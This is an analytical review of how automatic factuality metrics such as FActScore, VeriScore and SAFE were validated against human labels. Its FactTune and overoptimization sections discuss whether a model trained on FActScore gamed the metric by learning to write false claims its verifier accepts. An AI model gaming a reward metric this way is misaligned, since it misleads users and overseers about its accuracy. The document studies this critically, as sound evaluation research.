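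This explains how random labels could beat real estimators. A coin toss gives every model a score of about 50%, so its error is the distance between 50% and the model's actual score. InstructGPT and ChatGPT happened to be 7.5 and 8.3 points away. LLaMA with retrieval misestimated their scores by 14.1 and 17.1 points because it labeled too many claims as supported, even though it labeled individual claims much more accurately than a coin toss.

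Min and colleagues measured that ability separately, in an appendix, using the claims that people had corrected. They used the F1 for finding unsupported claims, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims rejected by the verifier that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects).

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
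| Reject every claim | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Random labels | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA, no evidence | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| NP alone | 70.0 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA, retrieval | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA, retrieval plus NP | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, no evidence | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval plus NP | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

ChatGPT with retrieval was the best verifier of single claims for all three models. LLaMA with retrieval had the smallest error rate in the comparison, 0.1 points on PerplexityAI, but its F1 there was only 51.1. On two of the three models, NP alone did slightly worse than a verifier that rejects every claim.

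The two tables together give a rough count of each kind of error. In ChatGPT's biographies, about 42 of every 100 claims were unsupported. The ChatGPT verifier rejected about 35, and its F1 of 80.2 implies that about 31 of those rejections were correct. It therefore wrongly accepted about 11 claims and wrongly rejected about 4, which made its score about 7 points too high. By the same calculation, LLAMA+NP made more mistakes, about 24 compared with 15, but they were split about evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. These offset each other, so its score was within half a point of the human score.

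Whether LLAMA+NP's two kinds of error cancel out depends on the model being tested. A more accurate model makes fewer unsupported claims that LLAMA+NP could wrongly accept and more supported claims that it could wrongly reject. If LLAMA+NP had made errors at the same rates on PerplexityAI's biographies as on ChatGPT's, its score would have been about 6 points too low, which accounts for more than half of the actual 9.9-point underestimate. On InstructGPT's biographies, the same rates would have made the score about 8 points too high, but it was 1.4 points too low. The error rates must therefore have been different for InstructGPT, and LLAMA+NP seems to have caught a larger share of its unsupported claims than of ChatGPT's.

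Adding NP makes a verifier accept fewer unsupported claims but reject more supported ones. LLaMA, even with retrieval, accepted the unsupported claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. NP rejected it because of a passage that describes him as Canadian. For LLaMA, the extra strictness improved the F1 and, on two models, the average. ChatGPT was less prone to accepting unsupported claims, so adding NP lowered its F1 on all three models. The researchers examined 30 of the ChatGPT verifier's errors and found that 70% came from passages that gave no direct evidence either way. For instance, a verifier may need to read an entire page to establish that an actor did not appear in a film.

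### Rankings and new models

The two estimators that Min and colleagues recommend, LLAMA+NP and ChatGPT with retrieval, both put the three models in the right order. A random ranking of three models would be right one time in six. The order was also easy to find because the human scores were 16 and 13 points apart. Even so, LLAMA+NP estimated the smaller gap, PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT, at 2.9 points instead of 13.2.

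The researchers then ran both estimators on biographies that 12 models wrote of 500 other people. They estimated that labelling these by hand, along with a thirteenth set written by humans, would cost $26,000 for all 6,500 texts. The two estimators' scores had a correlation of 0.99. But in the results Min and colleagues published with their software, GPT-4 scores 73.1% with one estimator and 59.9% with the other. ChatGPT scores 71.6% and 60.4%, so which of the two best models ranks first depends on the estimator. This larger set has no human labels, so it is unclear which estimator is more accurate. Both use the same extracted claims and retrieval method, so some of their agreement may come from shared mistakes.

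Min and colleagues advise running both estimators on any new model and reporting the correlation between them. This is inexpensive and can reveal a problem, but the estimators can both be wrong even when they agree. Determining which one suits a new model requires human labels of that model's answers, which the estimator was meant to make unnecessary.

A model trained to raise its FActScore, as researchers first attempted in 2023, is a new model in this sense. LLAMA+NP's error changed by more than 10 points between ChatGPT's biographies and PerplexityAI's. If training changes a model's writing enough to shift the error by a third of that, the estimator could account for all of an apparent 3-point gain. The shift is probably smaller between two versions of one model than between two different products, but Min and colleagues did not test this.

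### Replication with open models

FActScore depended on the commercial models InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the original LLaMA weights later became hard to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the pipeline as *OpenFActScore*, which runs on any Hugging Face model. They tested four verifiers on the labels from the 2023 human study. The table compares the scores these verifiers produced with those from the two estimators recommended in 2023. The last column is the difference between PerplexityAI's score and InstructGPT's.

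| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of the three errors | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | | 29.0 |
| LLAMA+NP (2023) | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval (2023) | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
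| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 | 15.3 |

Gemma and Llama 3.1 estimated the human scores about as accurately as the 2023 estimators had, which is good evidence that the method does not need commercial models. Accuracy again varied with the model being tested. Qwen's estimate was within 0.3 points of the human score for InstructGPT but 18.9 points away for PerplexityAI.

All four verifiers ranked the three models correctly, even Olmo, whose scores were 11 to 25 points too high. A correct ranking of these models is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is accurate. Every verifier in the table also understated the gap between the worst and best models, by 4 to 19 points. Imperfect sensitivity and specificity usually shrink the gaps between models in this way.

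Lage and Ostermann tested claim extraction separately. They matched each extracted claim with the most similar claim in the human-corrected list and measured the similarity with BERTScore. Gemma averaged 0.867 and Olmo 0.864. This shows that the extracted claims resemble human ones, but an extractor could skip half the claims in a sentence without lowering its score.

For the final version they chose Olmo to extract claims and Gemma to verify them, and scored ten of the models from the larger 2023 set. The new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with both sets of original scores. The original scores are also automatic, so the correlation doesn't directly measure agreement with people. The new scores are much lower, with GPT-4 getting 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% in the original sets.

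The extraction step may explain part of this drop. Gemma scored ChatGPT at 60.0% using human-corrected claims, but at 46.5% using claims extracted by Olmo for a different set of people. The new people were probably not harder to write about, since both 2023 estimators scored ChatGPT slightly higher on them than on the original 183.

### VeriScore's validation outside biographies

Min and colleagues tested FActScore on one other kind of text, ChatGPT's summaries of ten research papers on language processing. The estimate was 73.6% and the human score was 66.2%, a gap of 7.4 points. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore in 2024 for a wider range of answers. They argue that FActScore's extraction is too closely tied to biographies. It can produce claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which no one can check with a web search because the claim does not name the person. It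 also extracts opinions and hypothetical examples, which count against the model as unsupported.

VeriScore's extractor takes claims from an answer one sentence at a time. Its input also includes the user's question and up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace "his" with a name. Song and colleagues compared this extractor with the one in SAFE, another 2024 metric, which adapts FActScore's extraction prompt and checks claims with Google. Three annotators read 120 passages from eight sources, including biographies, Reddit answers and short stories. For each passage, they chose which extractor's list of claims better covered the verifiable content and contained less unverifiable material.

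The annotators preferred VeriScore's list 93% of the time, choosing SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 passages (a kappa of 0.77). The result is clear, but the annotators were asked about the exact property that VeriScore's prompt is designed to produce. To save time and money, the researchers also left out SAFE's last step, which removes claims not worth checking. They did not compare VeriScore with FActScore, although the 2025 dissertation *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* describes the 93% as a preference over both SAFE and FActScore.

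Song and colleagues left SAFE's last step, a relevance check, out of VeriScore for two reasons. In a small test on five texts, the check removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant. They also note that the models in their experiments did not insert unrelated facts. Models trained on factuality rewards can behave differently. In 2026, Amatya and colleagues found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for methods that produce long answers.

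Song and colleagues tested four language models as verifiers on 320 claims that their annotators had checked against search results. All three annotators labelled 50 of these claims and agreed unanimously on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. GPT-4o did best overall, with an F1 of 0.841 for supported claims and 0.731 for unsupported ones. Labelling every claim as supported would have given an F1 of 0.71 for supported claims.

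These two F1 values and the human labels (176 supported, 144 unsupported) imply that GPT-4o wrongly accepted 57 claims and wrongly rejected 7. It labelled 80% of the claims correctly, but it would have reported that 71% were supported when the annotators found 55%. The ChatGPT verifier in FActScore also overestimated the share of supported claims, but by less.

Prompting GPT-4 and GPT-4o cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. To reduce this cost, Song and colleagues trained two small open models to imitate the GPT models, Mistral for extraction and Llama 3 for verification. The paper's text reports an F1 of 0.841 on the human labels for Llama 3, but the results table lists this figure for GPT-4o and has no entry for the trained Llama 3. It is therefore unclear how well the cheaper verifier agrees with people or whether it is lenient like GPT-4o.

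Song and colleagues used human judgments to test VeriScore's two main steps in many kinds of text. They did not have people score whole answers from several models and compare the averages with VeriScore's, so it has no equivalent of FActScore's error rate. A correct average would also be harder to define outside biographies, because many claims there are difficult to settle. One example is the claim that a 1968 championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. For 15 claims that the annotators had found inconclusive, the researchers looked for better evidence by reading the full web pages and searching again. They confirmed one claim and found weak evidence against another.

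Later work has changed the verifier again. Rajendhran and colleagues trained their faster metric on VeriScore's labels, so it can inherit VeriScore's errors. *Only Say What You Know* uses GPT-5, which did not exist when Song and colleagues collected their human labels. GPT-5 probably judges single claims better than GPT-4o did, but the FActScore results show that a better verifier of single claims can still give a less accurate average. The answers being tested have also changed. According to the 2025 dissertation, VeriScore works best on claims like those in Wikipedia and is becoming less able to distinguish between models as they improve.

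## Training on FActScore and checking the result with people and GPT-4, 2023

The validation of FActScore covered only models that had not been trained to score well on it. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used FActScore to select between answers and trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on the selections. They then had people and GPT-4 check whether the trained models made fewer errors. The final version of the paper (2024) uses larger test sets and reports how many answers people rated.

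### From scores to preference pairs

The method needs no human labels. Tian and colleagues applied it to two tasks, short biographies and medical questions, in four steps:

1. Llama-1-7B writes 10 biographies of each of 288 well-known people, and 6 answers to each of 900 questions about 150 medical conditions. Every person and condition has a Wikipedia article.
2. FActScore rates each answer, with GPT-3.5 as the extractor and a copy of Llama-1-7B fine-tuned for fact-checking as the verifier.
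3. The program compares every answer with every other answer to the same prompt, marks the one with the higher score as preferred, and drops ties.
4. A Llama model first learns to imitate all the answers, good and bad. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. DPO then trains the SFT model on the pairs.

Ten answers make 45 pairs and six make 15, so there are at most 12,960 pairs for biographies and 13,500 for medicine. Tian and colleagues call the resulting model FactTune-FS, and the SFT model is its baseline.

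For each pair, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ( λ [ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] )

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities under the SFT model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant λ, written β in the paper, controls how close the model must stay to the SFT model.

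DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so it treats a pair scored 0.71 and 0.70 the same as a pair scored 0.95 and 0.40. Each biography contains about 20 claims, so one wrong verdict changes its score by about 0.05, which is enough to reverse a close pair. Random reversals mostly just slow training, but systematic ones are more harmful. If the verifier tends to accept false claims that sound plausible, DPO can teach the model to write them.

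### Results on the training metric

The table shows results from the final version for 125 people and 100 medical conditions that were not in the training data. The counts come from FActScore. For the medical conditions, GPT-3.5 also checked whether each claim was relevant to the question, and only relevant claims counted as correct. Tian and colleagues skipped this check for biographies because nearly every claim was about the right person, so irrelevant claims do not explain those scores.

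| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Share correct | Medicine: correct / incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT | 13.5 / 6.5 | 0.696 | 10.0 / 6.9 | 0.600 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-FS | 14.5 / 3.7 | 0.812 | 12.6 / 4.2 | 0.746 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-MC | 9.7 / 2.4 | 0.819 | 11.5 / 5.6 | 0.668 |
| Llama-2, SFT | 13.5 / 6.5 | 0.687 | 10.7 / 6.2 | 0.627 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-FS | 19.3 / 2.8 | 0.880 | 13.3 / 3.0 | 0.809 |
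| Llama-2, FactTune-MC | 11.7 / 3.5 | 0.783 | 12.9 / 5.3 | 0.706 |

Testing on new people shows that the model did not simply memorize facts about the people in the training set, but it does not show that the model became more accurate, because FActScore is still used to score the output. A model that had learned to write the kinds of false claims that FActScore accepts would get similar scores.

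FactTune-MC, a variant trained without Wikipedia or FActScore's verdicts, gives some indirect reassurance. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer is the claim's score. With Llama-1, this variant reached the same biography precision as FactTune-FS, so a model can raise its FActScore a good deal without any chance to learn the metric's mistakes. It did so partly by writing less, with about four fewer correct claims per biography. The reassurance is also limited because FActScore's verifier is a version of Llama-1-7B too, and may rate the same false claims as true.

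### Ratings by crowdworkers

For the human check, Tian and colleagues paid participants about $16 to $18 an hour through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each participant received a prompt, an answer and the title of the Wikipedia article to check it against, then counted all the facts in the answer and the incorrect ones. These counts gave a human-rated accuracy. The check covered 25 answers each from the SFT and FactTune-FS versions of Llama-1-7B.

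| | SFT | FactTune-FS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, people | 0.582 | 0.846 | 0.264 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 | 0.252 |
| FActScore minus people | +0.087 | +0.075 | −0.012 |
| Medicine, people | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.176 |
| Medicine, FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 | 0.272 |
| FActScore minus people | −0.128 | −0.032 | +0.096 |

The participants divided the text into facts themselves, which labellers in many validation studies do not have to do. The comparison therefore covers FActScore's claim extraction as well as its verifier. However, two totals per answer cannot show which claims the people and the metric disagreed about.

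The FActScore values in this table differ from those in the main results, where the same two kinds of Llama-1 model scored 0.696 and 0.812 on biographies and 0.600 and 0.746 on medicine. The first version of the paper gives no reason for this. The final version states that the check used a subset of 25 answers per model, which is the only available explanation and probably an incomplete one. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 (an assumption, since the paper gives none), an average of 25 has a standard error of 0.04. The trained model's 0.921 on biographies is then almost three standard errors above 0.812, which would be unusual for a random subset.

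The human check may also have used earlier models, because its figures are identical in both versions of the paper even though the datasets and main results changed. In the first version, Llama-1's FActScore rose from 0.568 to 0.812 on biographies and from 0.630 to 0.707 on medical questions. The medical gain was therefore 0.077 in the first version and 0.146 in the final one, but 0.272 on the answers that people rated. People thus confirmed an improvement on a set of answers where FActScore had risen unusually far.

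### Metric gain and human gain

A change in the difference between FActScore and human ratings would distort the measured improvement, but a constant difference would cancel when the "before" score is subtracted from the "after" score. If FActScore rises faster than the human rating, part of the increase comes from something that the metric rewards and people don't see. In outright reward hacking, the human rating would fall while FActScore rose.

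In biographies the two gains were almost equal, at 26.4 points according to people and 25.2 according to FActScore. In medicine the gain was 17.6 points according to people and 27.2 according to FActScore, so about a third of the metric's gain does not appear in the human ratings. The improvement in medicine is still large. The share of facts that people rated incorrect fell by more than half, from 33.8% to 16.2%, and they made these ratings without using FActScore's claims or verdicts. The raters would have to be very biased to produce such a drop if there had been no improvement.

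The extra 9.6 points could have several causes. For example, the model may have overfit to FActScore by learning to write medical claims that the verifier wrongly accepts.

Alternatively, people may have been more lenient than FActScore toward correct claims that the Wikipedia article doesn't mention. FActScore marks these as unsupported, but a person asked to count incorrect facts may well not count them. This would explain why, before training, FActScore was 12.8 points stricter than people on medical answers but 8.7 points more lenient on biographies. Training would then favour claims that the article does make, so FActScore would rise by more than the number of errors falls. In that case, the model has adapted to the metric, but this does readers little harm.

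Rater mistakes could also contribute to the discrepancy. Labelling errors multiply the difference between two averages by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the raters accepted 90% of the correct facts and caught 75% of the errors, that factor was 0.65, and a true gain of 27 points would have looked like 17.6. Rater mistakes could explain the whole discrepancy only if FActScore recorded nearly all of the true gain, which is unlikely given its own errors.

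The same reasoning makes the close match in biographies slightly less reassuring. In the 2023 validation by Min and colleagues, the two recommended versions of FActScore captured only 71% and 85% of the human-rated difference between the best and worst models. At those rates, a real gain of 26.4 points should have measured about 19 to 22 points. FActScore showed a gain of 25.2, so there may be slight overfitting in the biographies too.

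With 25 answers per model, none of these explanations can be distinguished from chance. Under the same assumed standard deviation of 0.2, each gain has a standard error of about 0.06, or 6 points, so both gains measured by people are clearly above zero. The 9.6-point discrepancy in medicine has a standard error of roughly 6 to 8 points, depending on how closely FActScore and people agree about single answers, so it is less than two standard errors from zero. The data are consistent with anything from no overfitting to a FActScore gain that is more than half spurious.

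The human raters and FActScore both relied on Wikipedia, so if an article contains an error that the model repeats, both count it as correct. Comparing their ratings can reveal that FActScore misjudged a claim against the article, but not that the article was a poor standard. The human ratings also covered only Llama-1. The largest gains FActScore measured were with Llama-2, where the number of correct claims per biography rose from 13.5 to 19.3, and nobody rated those answers by hand.

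### Error counts from GPT-4

In the second check, GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer, and Tian and colleagues plotted each model's average count against the average number of errors found by FActScore. The plot has six points: the SFT model, FactTune-FS and FactTune-MC, each for biographies and for medicine. Tian and colleagues describe the two counts as highly correlated but give no coefficient. They report that GPT-4 found significantly fewer errors in FactTune-FS's answers than in the SFT model's on both tasks. They don't give the prompt or the number of answers that GPT-4 evaluated.

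*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which has three of the same authors, gives an idea of how such counting works. It uses a prompt that asks GPT-4 to count the factual inaccuracies in a chatbot's response and to be critical, because "eloquent responses may still contain many inaccuracies". GPT-4 writes an analysis and then gives a single number.

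Checking with GPT-4 is much simpler than FActScore because it takes one call to one model and no search. GPT-4 receives no reference text and relies on what it learned in training. It usefully complements the crowdworkers because it doesn't depend on one Wikipedia article, and Mitchell and colleagues found that it was right more often than crowdworkers when the two disagreed. But GPT-4 can easily miss an invented detail about a person it knows little about. It also doesn't produce a list of checked claims, so nobody can tell whether GPT-4 and FActScore counted the same errors.

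A model can also lower its error count by writing less. With Llama-1, FactTune-MC's biographies had 63% fewer incorrect claims than the SFT model's according to FActScore, but its error rate per claim was only 40% lower. This matters less for the main comparison, because FactTune-FS wrote almost as many claims as the SFT model. Length still affects the correlation, because two judges will tend to agree that shorter answers contain fewer errors, even if they disagree about which claims are wrong.

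The six points are weak evidence for other reasons as well. Tian and colleagues divided GPT-4's counts by the highest count for each task, so one point per task is fixed at 1.0 and only four can vary. Most importantly, a correlation does not compare the sizes of the two improvements. Suppose training cut the errors per answer from 10 to 4 according to FActScore and from 10 to 8 according to GPT-4, with a third model at 7 and 9. The correlation would be 1, although GPT-4's counts would show only a third of the improvement. The human check allows the sizes of the improvements to be compared, but the published plot was designed to show agreement in direction.

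GPT-4 and FActScore may also make some of the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that when 32 language models judged whether one text follows from another, they were all wrong on far more items than would be expected if their errors were independent.

Developers later combined error counting with claim extraction and search. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader based on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The grader lists every claim relevant to the prompt, checks the claims in batches of ten with a web browser, and marks each as true, false or unsure, which gives an error rate per claim. This removes the main faults of the 2023 method because the grader has evidence, the number of claims is known, and irrelevant claims do not count. It also makes the LLM judge much more like a factuality score, so comparing the two is a weaker test than comparing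 FActScore with GPT-4's unaided error count.

### Changes that the accuracy checks did not measure

Human-rated accuracy and GPT-4's error counts measure only the factual accuracy of an answer. In a separate comparison of 100 answers, GPT-4 preferred FactTune-FS to the SFT model for fluency only 33% of the time, but preferred FactTune-MC 75% of the time. The first version of the paper reports that GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS less conversational than the SFT model in 78% of 40 comparisons with Llama-1.

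In a sample biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig, the FactTune-FS version is shorter and plainer than the SFT version. It names the same two films, *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America*, twice in five sentences, first as films she starred in and then as films she wrote and directed. It also wrongly says she was nominated for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in. Repeating films this way can add supported claims without telling the reader much, though one sample does not show what the model does on average.

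*FLAME* (2024) tested a similar form of DPO and found that training for either factuality or instruction following alone may make the other worse. Combining the two kinds of preference pairs improved both.

The human check did not settle whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of question. Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chatbot version of Llama-2, on the preference pairs of one task and tested it on the other. FActScore rose from 0.774 to 0.796 on biographies and from 0.619 to 0.635 on medicine, between a third and a half of the gain from training on the same task as the test. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) repeated the approach with Llama 3 and several alternatives to DPO. Nearly all of them raised FActScore on biographies, but nearly all did poorly on three other kinds of question, including questions with false premises. An improvement on biographies can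 therefore be specific to biographies, even when human checkers confirm it.

### FactTune and the overoptimization curves

Tian and colleagues presented both checks as tests for overoptimization, citing the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. Those experiments used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Because this model could score any number of answers, Gao and colleagues could track the whole rise and fall of true quality as they optimized against proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

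Besides the curve for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted one for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With d again as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R was

- best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

R is 0 at the start, and α and β depend on the method and the proxy. R peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α / 2β for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 2.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested its prediction up to n = 60,000.

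They link the two constants to different faults in the proxy. Random noise lowers α, while the β term mostly reflects text unlike the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

The medical result for FactTune-FS could come from noise alone. In the simplest version of Gao and colleagues' noise model, the true gain is the proxy's gain multiplied by

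variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

In medicine, the gain measured by people was 65% of the gain measured by FActScore. This formula produces that ratio if the noise has a little over half the variance of true quality, so the shortfall is not evidence that quality had begun to fall.

It is not evidence of the opposite either. The invented example below uses the reinforcement learning formula with α = 0.176 and β = 0.0952. This formula also fits DPO.

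| Distance d from the starting model | True gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.176 |
| 2.3 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.176 |
| 6.3 | about 0 |

A human-rated gain of 0.176, the figure for medicine, is equally consistent with a model at d = 1 that would benefit from more training and a model at d = 4 that has already lost a fifth of its best gain. The gain in FActScore does not distinguish these cases, because nobody knows how fast FActScore rises with d. Tian and colleagues do not report the KL divergence of their models. Even knowing d would not be enough, because α and β are both unknown and countless curves pass through the starting point and one other point.

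The training was mild in one respect, since all the preference pairs came from Llama-1-7B before any factuality training. But using a fixed set of pairs does not prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, models with a loose constraint performed best after only 25% of the data and then got worse. The largest models in that study, with 6.9 billion parameters, were less prone to this than those with 1 billion, which is somewhat encouraging for Llama-1-7B.

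Tian and colleagues would have needed human ratings at several points during training, or for several values of λ, to find out where FactTune-FS stood relative to the peak. Ratings that were still rising at the last checkpoint would have shown that the model was before the peak. A single comparison can show only that the trained model was better than the SFT model. That is enough to rule out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, at least if the true goal is accuracy as the crowdworkers rated it.

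According to the paper's captions, the models do not suffer from "extreme reward overoptimization", and the human ratings support this for both tasks. The text makes the stronger claim that the results suggest the improvements "are not the result of exploitation of our evaluation protocol". This is a reasonable reading for biographies, but for medicine the ratings support it for about two thirds of the gain.

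## People and language models as rival references, 2023–2026

Crowdworkers' ratings served as the ground truth in the human check of FactTune, although one possible reason for the gap in its medical results was that the raters missed errors. A disagreement between a metric and a person about a claim does not by itself show which is wrong. Since 2023, several groups have re-examined disputed cases and found that the language model was right more often than the person. The strength of this evidence depends on who labelled the claims and who settled the disputes.

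### GPT-4 and crowdworkers

Mitchell and colleagues used GPT-4's error counts to compare models, so they checked those counts against human counts. They took 100 questions from ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and generated answers with the open model Falcon-40B-instruct. They chose this model because GPT-4 found an error in about half of its answers. GPT-4 and crowdworkers each counted the errors. Since two readers can divide the same mistake into different numbers of facts, the researchers reduced each count to whether the answer contained any error.

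GPT-4 and the crowdworker gave the same label to 61% of the answers. Because GPT-4 flagged about half of them, someone labelling answers without reading them would have matched it about 50% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.22. Some of the matches are also weaker than they look, because the two counted as agreeing even when they objected to different sentences.

The researchers then carefully labelled 30 of the disputed answers themselves. They sided with GPT-4 on 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points, and concluded that it was significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with limited time. The 95% interval is roughly 61% to 92%, which is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 had an advantage but leaves the size of that advantage uncertain. They were also judging a method that the rest of their paper relied on, and they describe no blinding.

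### SAFE and the "superhuman" claim

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, made a stronger claim for SAFE, the metric that Song and colleagues later compared with VeriScore. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes a Google query and uses the short extracts it gets back to write the next one. After several rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

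Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that people had already labelled for the FActScore study. SAFE gave the same label as the annotators on 72% of them. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. They described this performance as superhuman in the first version of the paper.

Neither study re-examined the cases where the model and the people agreed. The model's overall accuracy depends on those cases too:

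accuracy = A × a + (1 − A) × w

Here A is the share of cases on which the two labels agree, a is the share of those agreed labels that are right, and w is the share of disputes in which the model's label is right. The table applies the formula to both studies and assumes that the people were right in every dispute where the model was wrong, which is the most favourable assumption for them.

| | GPT-4 and crowdworkers | SAFE and annotators |
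|---|---|---|
| Agreement (A) | 61% | 72% |
| Disputes won by the model (w) | 77% | 76% |
| Every agreed label right: model's accuracy | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Every agreed label right: people's accuracy | 70.1% | 78.7% |
| A tenth of agreed labels wrong: model's accuracy | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| A tenth of agreed labels wrong: people's accuracy | 64.0% | 71.5% |

Mistakes among the agreed labels, which were not checked, lower both accuracies equally, so the model's lead stays at about 21 points in the first study and 15 in the second. Such mistakes therefore do not weaken the finding that SAFE beat these annotators. But if a tenth of the agreed labels are wrong, SAFE's own error rate doubles from about 7% to 14%.

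The FActScore annotators worked quickly, which is one objection to the word "superhuman". Their 76 hours of labelling come to about 17 seconds per claim. But they had fact-checking experience, and pairs of them agreed on 88% to 96% of labels. If two people disagree on a tenth of claims because of independent mistakes, each is wrong about 5% of the time. The table implies that the annotators were wrong at least 21% of the time, and haste alone can hardly explain the difference unless it led them all to the same mistakes.

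Some of the disagreement arises because the annotators judged whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE searched the web. For a true claim that Wikipedia omits, "unsupported" is the correct label under the annotators' instructions but the wrong one under SAFE's. Min and colleagues had found support on the web for three of 30 "unsupported" claims. At that rate, the choice of source would account for about 4 of the 28 points of disagreement. With only 30 claims, the true rate could be as high as a quarter, which would raise the figure to about 11 points. The web does have an advantage over Wikipedia as a source, but this is little evidence of how well SAFE or the annotators judge what they read.

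Wei and colleagues also settled the disputes themselves. Only a large bias could have created the result, since SAFE would still have won half the disputes if they had wrongly favoured it in 26 of its 76 wins. But their procedure rules out the broadest reading of the claim, because SAFE was judged against the answers of people who had more time and the whole web to search. SAFE did better than annotators working quickly from Wikipedia, and nobody compared it with a careful fact-checker using the same search engine.

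### Summaries, where the article is the evidence

Language models have matched human labels much less closely on summaries. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) prompted three models to rate the faithfulness of summaries in the FRANK collection from 1 to 5. The partial correlation with human labels, the same measure the FRANK study used, was 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and −0.09 for Google's PaLM-2. BERTScore, which only measures text similarity, had reached 0.27 in the FRANK study.

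Human error is a less likely explanation here, because the annotators had the whole article and their majority vote had closely matched an expert's labels. The prompt may have hurt the models' performance, however, since it asked for a single number "without any explanation", whereas Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-4 write an analysis first. When Fu and colleagues instead used the same models to generate and answer questions about each summary, the overall correlations were still close to zero.

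An attentive crowdworker can check a summary, but checking an ELI5 answer may require a long search or knowledge of physics or medicine. Outperforming people on ELI5 therefore doesn't make GPT-4 the better reference wherever the two disagree.

### OpenAI's checks of its own graders

OpenAI uses language models to measure the error rates it publishes in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 describes how people checked one such grader. The grader searched the web and looked for minor and major errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. People independently judged the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI staff then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did, which gave OpenAI confidence in using it.

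The card's section on hallucinations gives neither the number of claims nor the human reviewers' qualifications. It also omits the share of disagreements resolved in the grader's favor, so w in the formula above is unknown. The reviewers saw only the claims the grader had extracted, so they could not catch errors in sentences it had skipped.

The 75% agreement between the grader and people is oddly low for text with so few errors. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the card, gives the share of incorrect claims as 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning version, 9.6% for its faster version, 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Two labellers who each flagged a random 10% of claims as incorrect would agree on 82% of all claims. If people flagged no more claims than the grader did, the grader must have flagged at least 12.5% of the sample to produce 25% disagreement,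 and more if both ever flagged the same claim. OpenAI probably tested the grader on a sample with more errors than usual, unless a match also required agreement on whether an error was major or minor.

An overall agreement rate also doesn't show how often the grader flags correct claims, which is the figure that matters most for a model with few errors. If the grader flagged 3% of correct claims, false alarms would make up about 2.9 of the 4.5 points reported for GPT-5's reasoning version. The comparison between models could still hold, since false alarms would raise every model's figure by a similar amount. The same section describes the separate o3 grader for public benchmark prompts but reports no human check of it.

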